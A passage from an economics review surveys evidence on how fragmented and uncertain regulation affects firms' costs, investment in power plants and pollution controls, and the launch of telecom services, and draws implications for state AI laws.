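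To check the score, the economists counted how many agencies named each company in the Federal Register. Companies with higher scores were named by more agencies. The final data contain 60,573 company-years, each covering one company in one year, according to Kalmenovitz and colleagues' 2026 summary of the published work.

The statistical comparison controls for permanent differences between companies and for anything that affected a whole industry in a given year. In effect, it tests whether a retailer whose score rose more than other retailers' scores in 2011 did worse than those retailers in 2012. It also controls for the company's size, the number of topics in its report and how many words the government published on those topics. Controlling for the word count matters because an agency that writes more rules could raise costs even if authority were not divided.

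The published paper concludes that fragmentation raises companies' costs, lowers their productivity, profitability and growth, deters new entrants and makes small firms more likely to leave. The table gives effect sizes from the December 2022 draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues for a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's score. A standard deviation measures how widely values typically spread around their average.

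| Outcome in the following year | Change |
|---|---|
| Overheads as a share of assets | Up 3.8 percent of a standard deviation |
| Productivity (output for given labour and capital) | Down 3.2 percent of a standard deviation |
| Profit as a share of assets | Down 4.7 to 5.0 percent of a standard deviation |
| Growth in sales | Down 4.2 percent of a standard deviation |
| Growth in assets | Down 5.7 percent of a standard deviation |
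| Stock-market flotations by competitors | 0.67 fewer |
| Competitors leaving the company's field | 8.6 percent more |
| Total number of competitors | 6.1 fewer |

The first five rows are easy to misread. The 3.8 percent rise in overheads is a percentage of the typical spread between companies, not of overheads themselves. It equals about one extra cent per dollar of assets, or $10 million a year for a company with $1 billion in assets. The effects on productivity and growth are small compared with the ordinary differences between firms. The effect on competition looks larger, because the median company in the sample had 26 competitors.

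These numbers are for a fairly modest rise in the score of one standard deviation, or 0.027. A company's score would rise by about that much if a topic that filled a tenth of its annual report went from being split equally between two agencies to being split equally among four. The AI rules on a retailer's hiring software and chatbots probably concern much less than a tenth of its report. On this evidence, a patchwork of AI rules would have a small effect on the accounts of a large, diversified company, and a larger one on a company whose whole business is a chatbot for patients or a tool for screening job applicants.

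Fragmentation was not just a proxy for the amount of regulation. The number of words on a company's topics had no clear link to its productivity, though companies with more words also grew more slowly. Calomiris, Mamaysky and Yang (2026), in *Measuring the Cost of Regulation*, measured the overall burden by how much executives discuss regulation on calls with investors. Companies with more exposure grew more slowly and were less profitable, and most of the effects were weaker for larger firms. Neither word counts nor investor calls measure strictness exactly. For example, a one-line ban is much stricter than a long rule on record-keeping.

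### Whether duplication or inconsistency does the damage

Several agencies can burden a company by asking for the same thing twice or for different things. In the draft's example, two agencies might each require a form with the same pollution measurements, or one might require metric units and the other imperial. Inconsistent requests take more time than duplicate ones and can also leave a company unsure what it has to do.

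Kalmenovitz and colleagues separated duplication from contradiction by looking at which agencies wrote each document. Agencies that write a rule together are unlikely to contradict each other in it, so the remaining burden should be mostly duplication. The researchers identified the topics on which two or more agencies wrote most of the documents together, then the companies whose annual reports dealt mainly with those topics. Fragmentation harmed these companies less on nearly every measure. The estimated effect of the fragmentation score on overheads was 0.545 in general and 0.432 for these companies, about a fifth lower.

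They conclude that inconsistency does more harm than duplication. The figures for overheads only partly support this, since about four-fifths of the effect remained even when agencies mostly worked together. The test may understate the role of inconsistency, because a topic counts as cooperative if just over half its documents are joint, and agencies can still contradict each other in the rest. It could also overstate that role, because topics on which agencies cooperate may differ in other ways. Bank regulators, for example, have often written rules together for decades.

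For state AI laws, whether the laws conflict matters more than the score. Twelve states with identical laws on companion chatbots would score 1 − 1/12, or 0.92, and so would twelve states with contradictory laws. In the first case, companies could comply with little more than one set of disclosures. Political deepfakes are closer to the second case, because some states allow them with a disclaimer and others ban them.

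### How far the federal results apply to states

Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied federal agencies, and their score leaves out state law. An American insurer, whose main regulators are the states, could have a low score and still answer to fifty insurance departments. When two federal agencies share a topic, both usually have authority over a company nationwide, so it cannot avoid either. A company facing different state rules can leave a state, launch there last or, where the rules do not conflict, follow the strictest one everywhere. But the president can order federal agencies to cooperate, while no one can order California and Texas to do so. The costs of divided state rules could therefore be higher or lower than those in the table.

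The study also provides little evidence about timing. Slower asset growth is consistent with companies starting fewer projects, but the economists did not observe when anyone launched a product. The sample includes only publicly traded companies, so the new entrants in the table are companies that went public or moved in from another industry. A startup that gave up before going public would not appear.

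Causation could run the other way, since a company in trouble might attract the attention of more agencies or write more about regulation in its annual report. The results held when the economists dropped companies that had changed industry or whose assets had changed by more than 20 percent. They also matched companies to topics at random 1,000 times to check that the pattern was not an accident of the method. They did not have a sudden change to study that divided oversight for some companies and not for others. According to the draft, they looked for one but found no topic whose fragmentation had changed sharply enough and that was important enough to enough firms. Their work also suggests that fragmentation does not arise at random. Officials are more likely to win promotion when their agency moves into topics outside its core expertise, according to the executive summary of *Regulatory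 Fragmentation*.

*The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, describes how Iftekhar Hasan of Fordham University and three co-authors tried to use the 2016 presidential election as the missing sudden change. A rise of one standard deviation in a company's fragmentation score made it about 21.7 percent less likely to become a takeover target. Analysts' forecasts of these companies' earnings also varied more, which suggests that divided oversight makes a company's prospects harder to judge. The drop in takeovers was largest for cash deals and for deals between companies in different states. The researchers attribute the cross-state result to the extra work of dealing with several state governments, though distance could also explain part of it.

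After President Trump took office in 2017 and average fragmentation fell, companies with high scores became more likely than their peers to be acquisition targets. This difference-in-differences comparison sets the change over time in one group against the change in another. But the new administration also published fewer rules and cut corporate taxes, and either could have made heavily regulated companies more attractive to buyers. In the 2022 draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, fragmentation rose for energy conservation and endangered species even as the average fell, because the agencies in charge lost funding and other agencies wrote a larger share of the remaining rules.

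### State privacy laws and hospital records

Medical privacy offers evidence on the effects of state laws themselves. Federal law sets a minimum standard for how hospitals handle patients' information, and states can add stricter limits. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, Miller and Tucker (2009) used differences between states' laws, and changes in those laws over time, to study whether hospitals adopted electronic medical records. Stricter laws could encourage adoption by making patients more willing to accept electronic records, or discourage it by limiting how freely hospitals could share the data.

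Miller and Tucker found that state privacy laws slowed hospitals' adoption of electronic record systems. Much of a system's value comes from sending records to other hospitals, so each hospital that installs one gives its neighbours a reason to do the same. Laws that restricted disclosure weakened this effect and reduced adoption by up to 25 percent. People in states with strict privacy laws may also be more suspicious of electronic records, which would reduce adoption even without a law. Miller and Tucker addressed this with separate measures of how much a state's residents cared about privacy, and reached similar results.

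Although the laws differed between states, this is mainly a study of strictness. Most hospitals treat patients in one state and follow its law, so the study compares hospitals under strict laws with hospitals under looser ones. A uniform national law as strict as the strictest state's could have slowed adoption more than the patchwork did. The mechanism also applies to only some kinds of AI. It fits tools that need patient records from many hospitals much better than software that screens job applicants, which works just as well for one employer if its competitors do not use it.

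Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, studied health information exchanges, which let separate hospitals and clinics share patients' records. They found that the effect of privacy rules depended on whether a state had also passed laws giving the exchanges incentives. Privacy rules on their own could reduce the number of exchanges, both planned and operating. But among the states that offered incentives, only those that also required patients' consent before sharing their data saw a net increase in operating exchanges.

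The exchanges in those states also reported less concern about privacy than exchanges elsewhere. One plausible explanation is that the consent rule settled an argument that would otherwise have delayed the projects. In that case, the rule made the law stricter but also reduced uncertainty, and the reduced uncertainty mattered more. Another possibility is that states which passed both kinds of law were more supportive of the exchanges and helped them in other ways. These explanations are hard to separate with only fifty states divided among several combinations of laws.

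The result is a reason not to assume that every added AI rule slows adoption. A hospital might buy an AI system sooner if the law specified exactly how to obtain patients' consent, particularly if public money paid for part of the work. But neither study followed the companies that made the software, which sold to hospitals in many states and so, unlike a single hospital, faced many different state laws at once.

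## Energy investment when the rules were in doubt

Studies of company accounts mostly compare firms that all faced the same national politics. The American electricity industry allows sharper comparisons, because a court case or an unfinished bill has often left plant owners in some states unsure about a rule while owners in other states knew what to expect. Power stations also suit the theory that firms delay investment when rules are uncertain, because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars and cannot be moved to another state.

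### Waiting for states to open their markets

For most of the last century, an American electric utility that won approval for a new plant could charge its customers for it over the plant's whole life, even if the plant turned out to be a mistake. In the 1990s many states considered replacing this system with a competitive wholesale market, a reform known as restructuring. Restructuring mattered most to independent power producers, companies that build plants but have no captive customers. In states that kept the old system, these companies sold power largely on the local utility's terms.

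In 1998, Duke Energy's independent-power subsidiary began a plant at New Smyrna Beach in Florida, a state that had not restructured its electricity market. Local regulators supported the project, but three Florida utilities challenged it, and in 2000 the state's Supreme Court revoked a certificate that the plant needed.

Ishii and Yan looked for signs that producers held back until states had decided whether to restructure their electricity markets. California announced in 1994 that it intended to restructure and passed its law in September 1996. No company applied to build a new plant there in 1995 or 1996. Applications jumped in 1997 and kept rising. The announcement alone evidently wasn't enough to get producers to apply. However, these figures count applications, and companies often apply for several sites and build on one at most. California is also a single state, and other things changed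 there after 1996.

Ishii and Yan compared new capacity in 48 states from 1996 to 2000, dating each plant to the year when its owner spent most of the money, one or two years before it opened. States three years away from passing a restructuring law attracted much less investment than states with no law in prospect. The gap was smaller and less certain two years before a law and had disappeared one year before. This pattern makes sense if producers, who follow the debates closely, can predict the vote a year ahead. Converted from the logarithmic scale that Ishii and Yan used, the three-year estimate is roughly 75 percent less investment, with a margin of error from about 5 percent to more than 90 percent. The margin is wide partly because only about ten of the 240 combinations of state and year fell three years before a law.

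The comparison has two other weaknesses. A producer that avoided an undecided state could build in a different one, so some of the gap may reflect relocation instead of delay. A producer that was certain a law would pass might also have waited, because a plant would earn more in the new market, so some of the delay may not have been caused by uncertainty.

Ishii and Yan tried to separate the two motives with data on 20 large independent producers and the state and year in which each first invested. They fitted three models of how a producer decides:

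- It builds whenever the plant is worth more than it costs.
- It picks the most profitable year, judging by what it knows today.
- It also allows for what it will learn next year about whether the state has passed a law.

The last of these is the option value of waiting. The two models that let producers choose their timing fitted the data far better than the one that did not, but including option value did not improve the fit significantly. Ishii and Yan call their estimates preliminary. Before estimating the models, they also set each state's chance of passing a law based on its electricity prices, which may have put the option-value model at a disadvantage. They show fairly convincingly that producers timed their plants around the laws, but they have much less evidence that producers did so because of doubt about the laws rather than hope of better prices.

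Investment in states that never passed a restructuring law gives some support to the idea that doubt about the rules led producers to wait. Producers built in Florida and Mississippi because, according to Ishii and Yan, nobody expected those states to restructure, so there was nothing to learn by waiting. Their estimates fit this explanation better for Mississippi, where the chance of a law was 8 percent a year, than for Florida, where it was 14 percent a year and more than 50 percent over five years.

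### States that had changed their minds before

A legislature's past behaviour can also create doubt. Many states have renewable portfolio standards, which require electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from sources such as wind and solar. These standards create customers for wind farms, but a wind farm needs many years to earn back its cost, and a later legislature can repeal the standard.

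In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) found that these mandates raised investment in renewable plants on average, but significantly less in states that had earlier passed and then repealed a law to restructure their electricity industry. She used these repeals, which were separate from the mandates, to measure how much companies might distrust a state.

The theory of waiting explains only part of this. A producer waiting for California's law expected an answer within a year or two, but a wind developer in a state with a record of repeals has no such date. The developer is more likely to treat the mandate as worth less than its text suggests, and so to build less or build elsewhere.

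One weakness of the design is that states do not repeal electricity reforms at random. A repeal may follow a power shortage or a jump in prices, and either could put investors off for years even if they trusted the legislature as much as before. Past repeal is also only a proxy for how unstable companies believed the renewable mandates to be, which is what Fabrizio wanted to measure.

If the result carries over to AI, it applies most directly to incentives. Colorado's legislature replaced its AI law at the last moment, so companies there now have some reason to doubt the state's next promise, such as legal protection for firms that follow a recognised safety standard. Health information exchanges grew only where states combined incentives with consent rules, and those incentives would have been less effective if nobody had believed they would last.

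### Scrubbers and a lawsuit

The plants in these two studies make something people want to buy. A scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust, protects people from the plant but earns its owner nothing unless a rule puts a price on the pollution. Owners' decisions about scrubbers therefore show how doubt about the rules affects spending on protection.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule in 2005. Coal plants already had to hand in one permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and from 2010 plants in the eastern states under the rule would have to hand in two. Permits saved before 2010 would keep their full value, so plants had a reason to cut pollution straight away. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the region, went to court to be left out, arguing that their pollution did little harm in other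 states. In December 2008 the court let Minnesota out and kept Florida and Texas in.

*Waiting for the Courts* (Dorsey 2019) used difference-in-differences to compare plants in the three states with plants elsewhere under the same rule. Plants less sure of being regulated bought fewer scrubbers and cut pollution by 13 percent less on average. Many switched to scrubbers after the court upheld the rule. Dorsey estimates that the delay cost $124 million, about 1.4 percent of what the EPA expected the sulphur programme to cost the whole industry over five years.

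An earlier version, Dorsey (2017), *Waiting on the Courts*, describes the method in more detail. Among generating units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely than others under the rule to install one by 2009. Some of their owners seem to have bought lower-sulphur coal instead, which costs more to run on but lets them change course later. This result is weaker than the others and loses statistical significance in the strictest test. In 2010, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than others to install a scrubber. Scrubbers take one to two years to install, so the timing fits decisions made just after the ruling.

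The three states had less left to clean up than the other states under the rule. About 40 percent of their units already had scrubbers in 2004, against 15 percent in the others, and they emitted about half as much sulphur per unit of fuel. When Dorsey matched each unit with a similar one elsewhere, the gap was smaller but still clear. Plants in the three states had also responded much like the others to an earlier sulphur programme, and the gap appeared even among companies that ran plants in both groups of states. When he compared the three only with politically similar states, the gap was about the same size but no longer statistically significant, since he had to drop three-quarters of the data.

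The cost estimate is less stable than the finding of delay. The January 2017 draft put the cost at $386 million and the April draft at $252 million, two to three times the published figure. The April calculation multiplied the extra pollution in Florida and Texas by the price of permits, then subtracted the $81 million that Minnesota's plants saved by not buying scrubbers they turned out not to need.

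Dorsey's comparison also does not separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of expecting weaker rules. The lawsuit made future regulation less predictable for plants in the three states, and it also made strict regulation less likely. An owner who thinks a rule has a 60 percent chance of applying will spend less on complying than one who thinks it has a 95 percent chance, even if neither can gain anything by waiting. Either effect could explain the rush to install scrubbers after the ruling. The distinction hardly matters for the public, because the lawsuit delayed the clean-up either way.

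The effect depended on who would bear the loss. In the 2017 draft, the gap in pollution was about three times as large at plants that sold power in a competitive market as at plants whose prices a regulator set. A regulated utility could hope to add the cost of a scrubber to its customers' bills, while a competitive plant had to absorb it if the court threw out the rule.

### The mercury rule and its odds

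Coal plants also emit mercury and other toxic substances, and the federal rules on these emissions were in doubt for even longer. The EPA issued a mercury rule in 2005, and a court struck it down in 2008. The replacement, the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, became final in 2012, with a deadline that in practice fell in 2016. Several states challenged it, and the case reached the Supreme Court.

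During the gap, some states adopted their own mercury rules. These varied widely, with Florida planning a trading system and North Carolina setting a deadline later than the federal one. But companies had little doubt that most would stay in force. Connecticut and Maryland passed theirs as statutes, while agencies in Illinois and Massachusetts negotiated theirs with the owners of large coal plants, which led to fewer lawsuits. Gowrisankaran and colleagues know of only one state rule that faced a serious court challenge, Pennsylvania's, which was struck down. In this case, companies could predict the varied state rules better than the single national one.

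The economists used that difference to estimate how likely owners thought federal enforcement was. They studied 310 coal-burning units that sold power in competitive markets in the eastern United States, 93 under state rules and 217 under the federal rule. They used the units under state rules, whose rules were certain, to estimate the cost of installing controls or closing down. They then worked out what probability of federal enforcement would explain the choices made by owners of units under the federal rule.

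| Year | State of the federal rule | Units that closed or installed controls | Odds of enforcement, as owners saw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The EPA makes it final | 25 | 100 percent |
| 2013 | States are challenging it | 19 | 74 percent |
| 2014 | The Supreme Court takes the case | 9 | 43 percent |
| 2015 | The Court asks the EPA for a better justification but leaves the rule in force | 30 | About 100 percent |

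The 2014 dip is clear in the raw numbers, but the 43 percent estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 8 to 78 percent. When the model assumed the same equipment costs under state and federal rules, the estimated odds were about 30 percent. The money at stake explains the caution. By the model's estimate, complying with the federal rule cost $883 million a unit and closing a unit cost $327 million, while the average unit earned about $17 million a year.

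Gowrisankaran and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if the government had settled the question in 2012 instead of 2016, with the odds of enforcement kept at their average of 79 percent. Owners' profits rose by $1.39 billion, because fewer of them paid for controls or closures that they turned out not to need. Pollution also rose by 6.6 percent over 30 years, causing between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion in extra damage. Counting only owners' profits and pollution, an early decision could have left society anywhere from about $0.7 billion better off to about $0.4 billion worse off.

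A clear early decision on the pollution rule would have increased pollution. Many owners complied by closing plants, and uncertainty led some to close plants they would have kept open if the rule had been decided early. The economists give the example of a plant that would need $200 million of equipment if a court upholds a rule, which has a 50% chance of happening. If the owner has to decide before the ruling, the expected cost is $100 million, so a plant that would otherwise earn $150 million stays open and one that would earn $50 million closes. If the court ruled first, each plant would have a 50% chance of closing, so an early ruling makes the more profitable plant more likely to close and the less profitable one less likely.

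An early ruling can lead to more or fewer closures, depending on how many plants have low earnings. Suppose 200 plants would each earn less than $200 million, the equipment still costs $200 million, and the rule has a 79 percent chance of being enforced, so the expected cost is $158 million. If owners must decide before the court rules, they close every plant that would earn less than $158 million. With an early ruling, they close all 200 if the court upholds the rule and none if it doesn't, which averages 158 closures. Uncertainty therefore leads to 22 more closures than an early ruling if 180 of the plants would earn less than $158 million, and 58 fewer if only 100 would.

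Coal was in the first situation because cheap natural gas had cut many plants' profits close to zero or below. Doubt about the rule therefore led owners to close units that were already struggling. In the simulation, settling the question early left about 131 units open in 2016 instead of 127. If the plants had been comfortably profitable, most owners would have kept them running while the rule was in doubt, and an early decision would have reduced pollution.

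Four units is a small difference compared with the model's error. Its simulation of actual events has 126 units open in 2016, when the true number was 114, although an error of that kind may affect both simulated histories and largely cancel out. State and federal plants are also hard to compare because most state deadlines fell earlier, when gas was expensive and coal plants had better reasons to invest. The economists rely on the model to correct for that. They also model the decision for each unit separately, even where one company owned several.

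Legal doubt did little to shut down dangerous equipment in this case. In a simulation where the government paid the full cost of closing plants, pollution fell by about 27 percent, though the policy would have been expensive. Legal doubt reduced pollution much less, and it did so by making owners spend money on the wrong things.

### When protection waits as well

With both coal rules, owners put off buying equipment meant to protect the public. The economist Kip Viscusi had predicted this in 1983. In Viscusi's model, as Dorsey describes it, doubt about future regulation makes firms buy fewer pollution controls and build less new capacity, because they cannot undo either investment.

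Less new capacity means fewer new sources of harm, but fewer controls mean that existing sources do harm for longer. Regulatory doubt makes an industry safer only if the first effect outweighs the second, and in energy the balance has varied.

Gavriilidis and colleagues found that a rise in their newspaper-based index of climate policy uncertainty, which predicted lower investment among exposed firms, also lowers output and emissions across the economy and raises prices. Palikhe, Schaur and Sims (2024) used a similar index in *Environmental Policy Uncertainty* and found that firms in industries sensitive to environmental policy invest less when the index rises.

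*Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty*, a 2023 draft on American polluters, finds that firms that have trouble borrowing are less likely to invest in pollution control and more likely to release toxic substances. The pattern is stronger when future environmental rules are in doubt, which the researchers measured by close elections for governor and by what executives told investors. This suggests that a small company short of cash may cut protective spending first, since customers rarely notice when it is gone.

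In another draft, Wang reports the opposite. When climate policy was more uncertain, companies adopted more technology to reduce pollution, and their toxic emissions fell without a drop in production that could explain it. Wang notes that in these periods polluting firms were also more likely to face EPA penalties, had higher compliance costs and lost more of their institutional shareholders. This pressure may explain the difference. Inspectors and investors often watch polluters closely during political arguments about pollution, and a company under scrutiny has a reason to clean up whatever Congress later decides. The plants in Florida and Texas were unsure only whether one rule would apply to them, and nobody was going to punish them for waiting to find out.

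### Companies that went ahead

Regulatory doubt does not always explain a slump in investment, even when the two coincide. During the 1980s, American regulators began to review power plants after construction and sometimes refused to let utilities charge customers for costs they judged unwise. Utilities also built much less during this period. Thomas Lyon and John Mayo tested whether fear of such refusals caused the decline. According to Ishii and Yan, Lyon and Mayo concluded that utilities had built too much in the 1970s, and that this surplus explained most of their investment behaviour outside nuclear power.

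Ishii and Yan give several reasons why the result might not apply to restructuring. Lyon and Mayo's model does not allow firms to gain by waiting for information, so it could not have detected that motive. The firms Lyon and Mayo studied also had less at stake, because regulators rarely disallowed a plant's entire cost, while a failed reform could leave an independent producer's plant worthless. By 1997 American plants were used as heavily as they had been before 1970, which suggests that the old surplus of capacity had gone. These are fair points, but Lyon and Mayo's caution still holds for other industries. A drop in investment during a legal dispute may have begun before the dispute and for other reasons. If few hospitals were buying AI software in a state with an unsettled AI bill, a researcher would need to check whether they had just replaced their computer systems before blaming the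 bill.

Volker Hoffmann, Thomas Trautmann and Jens Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty: A Reason to Postpone Investments? Not Necessarily*, examined investment decisions by German power generators when the future of the European Union's carbon market was unclear. Some generators invested anyway, to secure resources before competitors did, to make better use of assets and skills they already had, or to relieve pressure from governments and the public.

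The study is a set of cases, so it cannot show how common such decisions are. It does show that the advantages of moving early, which the theory allows for, persuaded managers in an industry with very large sunk costs. Two of the three motives fit AI companies with little adjustment. A company that wants scarce computer chips or electricity for a data centre may have to commit before it knows what the law will be. A company under public pressure over teenagers' use of its chatbot may add protections before any state requires them.

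### How far power plants resemble AI systems

The energy studies are most useful for data centres and other AI projects with large sunk costs. They apply much less to an office that rents a writing assistant by the month, which has few sunk costs.

Most protective measures in AI also differ from scrubbers. A risk assessment costs a tiny fraction of what a scrubber does, and a company can often finish one in the weeks before a deadline. Complying too early therefore costs little, but so does waiting, so companies may still put the work off, though for months instead of years. Some safety work also benefits a company whatever the law requires. A company that tests its chatbot for dangerous advice avoids lawsuits and bad publicity, whereas a scrubber does nothing for a plant's owner except satisfy the rule. Expensive safety measures, such as outside audits or a large team of human reviewers,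 are more like scrubbers, and an AI company might well postpone them while a court or Congress decides whether to require them.

The coal plants were already running when the rules came into doubt, so owners who waited to buy scrubbers went on emitting sulphur. Similarly, if an AI company waits to add safeguards to a chatbot already on sale, its users bear the risk until it does. If the chatbot has not yet launched, doubt about the rules may delay the product along with its safeguards, as it delayed new power plants in California. Regulatory doubt is therefore more likely to reduce harm from unreleased products than from those with millions of users.

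Power companies work on much longer time scales than AI developers. Eleven years passed between the first federal mercury rule and the deadline for complying with the second, and a power station may still be running decades after that. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so one that waited four years for a court to rule would miss several generations of the technology. That gives it a stronger reason than a power company to go ahead before the law is settled, and it can change its product cheaply if it guesses wrong.

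Location matters less for software. A company can release software in one state later than in others with almost no change to the product, so doubt about that state's law is more likely to delay access for its residents than to delay the product itself, unless the state is as large as California.

The federal government's effort to override state AI laws may be the closest parallel to the lawsuit over the Clean Air Interstate Rule. California's requirements for automated decisions apply from January 2027, and an employer there who expects the federal government to cancel them is in much the same position as a Texas plant owner in 2006, facing an existing rule that may never bind them. The Texas owners who could not pass on their costs mostly waited to buy scrubbers until the court had ruled against them.

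## New telephone services held up by regulators

When a rule delays a new kind of telephone service, customers may have no substitute, whereas customers waiting for a delayed power station still get electricity from older plants. American regulators kept mobile phones and phone-company voice mail off the market for years, and economists later estimated what consumers lost. A federal agency and a federal court caused most of the delay, so these cases are better evidence of the harm from delay than of the effects of fragmentation.

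### Two late launches

In 1981 AT&T, which then ran most American telephone networks, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to offer voice messaging through its exchanges. The FCC feared that AT&T would subsidise the new service with money from ordinary phone customers, so it told AT&T to keep the service separate from the basic network. AT&T said this would take three years and add substantial costs. A few months later, the court judgment that broke up AT&T barred the regional Bell companies, which took over its local networks, from offering information services, including voice messaging. The court relaxed the ban in 1988, and the Bell companies launched voice messaging in 1990. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) estimates that it would otherwise have arrived five to seven years earlier.

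Mobile phones took longer. The FCC opened its inquiry in 1968 and the technology was ready by the early 1970s, but commercial service did not begin until late 1983, in Chicago. For much of that time, the FCC could not decide whether to give AT&T a monopoly, keep it out or let it compete with others. It eventually settled on two companies per city and planned hearings to choose between applicants, but the hearings seemed likely to become so complicated that it encouraged the applicants to form partnerships instead. Meanwhile, companies in Scandinavia and Japan were already selling mobile service using equipment invented at AT&T's laboratories. Hausman puts the American delay at seven to ten years.

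### Putting a price on a missing service

Hausman's method comes from the economist John Hicks, who in 1940 proposed treating a product that is not on sale as if its price were just high enough that nobody bought it. Economists call this the virtual price. Launching the product is then like cutting its price from the virtual price to the actual one. Some customers would have paid almost the virtual price, so they gain a lot, while others barely think the product worth buying and gain almost nothing. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the average customer gains half the difference:

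Yearly value = ½ × (virtual price − actual price) × 12 months × subscribers

Hausman estimated the demand for voice messaging from prices and subscriptions in 18 states between 1991 and 1994. A 1 percent higher price meant about 1.6 percent fewer subscribers. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises from its average of $8 a month, it reaches zero at about $13. Voice messaging was therefore worth $480 million a year more to its 16 million subscribers than they paid for it (½ × $5 × 12 × 16 million).

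He considered this a lower limit, since a small business might pay much more than $13 to avoid missing calls. His main estimate, $1.27 billion a year, uses a curve on which the elasticity stays the same however high the price goes. Ignoring the effect of income on demand, the value on that curve is:

Yearly value = yearly spending ÷ (elasticity − 1)

Small changes in the elasticity greatly change a service's estimated value. At 1.6, a service is worth about 1.7 times what customers spend on it, and at 1.2 it is worth five times what they spend. At 1 or below, the formula breaks down because the value is infinite. Hausman's estimate was 1.61 with a standard error of 0.52, so values near 1 are quite possible.

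For mobile phones, he estimated an elasticity of only 0.51, using data from the 30 largest metropolitan areas. He therefore counted only the part of the demand curve between current conditions and those of 1985, when the industry's figures begin, and got $49.8 billion a year. The straight-line method gave $24.2 billion. The lower figure deserves more weight, because an elasticity below 1 implies that total spending on mobile phones would keep growing however high the price rose.

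Hausman thought $24.2 billion was too low and preferred at least $31 billion. He reasoned that the straight-line demand curve implied a virtual price of $97 a month, when some customers already paid up to $125. But the calculation gives $24.2 billion only if $97 is the gap between the virtual price and the average bill of about $49. The virtual price is then about $146, so customers paying $125 are no reason to raise the estimate.

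Hausman valued the delay by estimating what consumers would have gained in 1983 if mobile phones had already been on sale for ten years. The estimate depends on how expensive and popular the older technology would have been.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year (1994 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher, demand halved | $16.7 billion |

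He puts the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion. In 1991 Jeffrey Rohlfs and two colleagues had estimated about $85 billion, assuming a ten-year delay. For voice messaging, the loss was about $1.1 billion in 1988 alone, even assuming the service would have cost 50 percent more then than it later did. Consumers can't recover the benefits they missed during the delay, although companies can catch up on investment they postpone.

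### What the discussants disputed

Ariel Pakes, one of two economists who commented on Hausman's paper in the same volume, trusted Hausman's simple arithmetic more than his statistics. Valuing a new product means estimating demand at prices nobody has charged, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the demand curve. Pakes also objected that Hausman had estimated demand for each service on its own, although voice messaging competed with answering machines and mobile phones competed with ordinary ones. He still found the lower estimates believable, since some customers would surely pay $5 a month more for voice messaging than it cost. He thought the estimated $1 billion loss from delaying voice messaging was, if anything, implausibly low.

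Pakes also listed harms that delay could prevent, which Hausman had left out. A company that launches early might raise the price of its older products, gain a dominant position, or sink money into a project under rules that regulators later change. He doubted that a well-meaning regulator would let any of these harms grow as large as the gains from the new services.

Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, thought a price only 50 percent higher was far too low for a launch in an earlier decade, because a mobile handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. If he is right, fewer people would have bought early mobile phones and the delay cost less than Hausman calculated. Rosston also pointed out that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given all the mobile frequencies to one operator. Waiting until 1981 produced two competitors, so competition may have given consumers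 back part of what they lost to the delay, which is another example of the option value of waiting.

Rosston suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission for voice messaging in order to push the phone companies into opening their networks to competitors. Hausman replied that this made consumers "the ultimate pawns in the regulatory game". The FCC said it feared that phone companies would subsidise voice messaging from other services. Hausman had estimated that such a subsidy would have cost the economy under $100,000, because customers hardly change their use of basic phone service when its price changes. Rosston answered that it could still move a lot of money from customers to companies and hurt the companies' rivals.

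As Pakes noted, Hausman's approach needs sales data, so it can estimate the cost of a delay only after the delay has ended. A legislature could not use it to decide whether to hold back a new AI product. Pakes preferred to estimate what people will pay for a product's features, which economists can sometimes do before launch.

### Counting services instead of valuing them

Hausman studied two successful services that regulators delayed. He could not observe services that companies never developed because they expected a long wait. Prieger (2002), in *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services*, looked for evidence of such services by separating the number of services companies created from the time each waited for approval.

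Suppose a phone company creates four services a year and approval takes twelve months. Cutting approval to one month would bring each service forward by eleven months, but the company would still launch four a year after that. If lighter regulation also encouraged it to create eight a year, customers would gain much more. A count of launches mixes these effects, especially just after a rule change, when services that had been waiting arrive all at once. Prieger's model separates the rate at which companies create services from the time each service spends with the regulator.

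He used a temporary period of lighter FCC regulation as an experiment. Companies created 60 to 99 percent more services in that period than his model predicts they would have under the stricter rules. He estimates that without the regulation, they would have introduced 62 percent more services over the whole period he studied.

Prieger applied a similar model to services that Indiana regulated. The state first used rate-of-return regulation, under which a phone company may charge enough to cover its costs and earn an approved profit. After Indiana moved the company to a lighter system, the company created services three times as fast and the expected approval delay almost disappeared. Prieger estimates that the company might have introduced up to 12 times as many services if the lighter system had applied throughout. That is the top of his range for one company in one state, so the tripling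 is the more cautious figure.

The type of price control also affects how many new services companies create. Under a price cap, regulators limit how fast prices can rise instead of limiting profit, so a company keeps more of what it earns from a popular new service. *A model for regulated product innovation and introduction with application to telecommunications* compares the two systems in the United States and finds that companies created more services under price caps. Some of the extra services in Indiana may have come from the prospect of higher profits rather than from quicker approval.

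Prieger shows in *The Timing of Product Innovation and Regulatory Delay* that when the cost of developing a product is falling, an extra day of expected regulatory delay puts off its introduction by more than a day. If approval will take a year, a company that finishes a month early still has to wait a year for the revenue, but it can save on development costs now by waiting a month. It therefore starts development later as well as waiting longer for approval. The same reasoning could apply to AI products, since the computing they need keeps getting cheaper.

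These studies count services without weighing them, so a minor calling feature counts as much as voice mail. The companies also knew about some rule changes in advance and may have held back services until the lighter rules took effect, which would exaggerate the difference between the two periods. But a threefold rise is large enough that the lighter rules probably had some real effect.

### When Congress overrode the states on mobile rates

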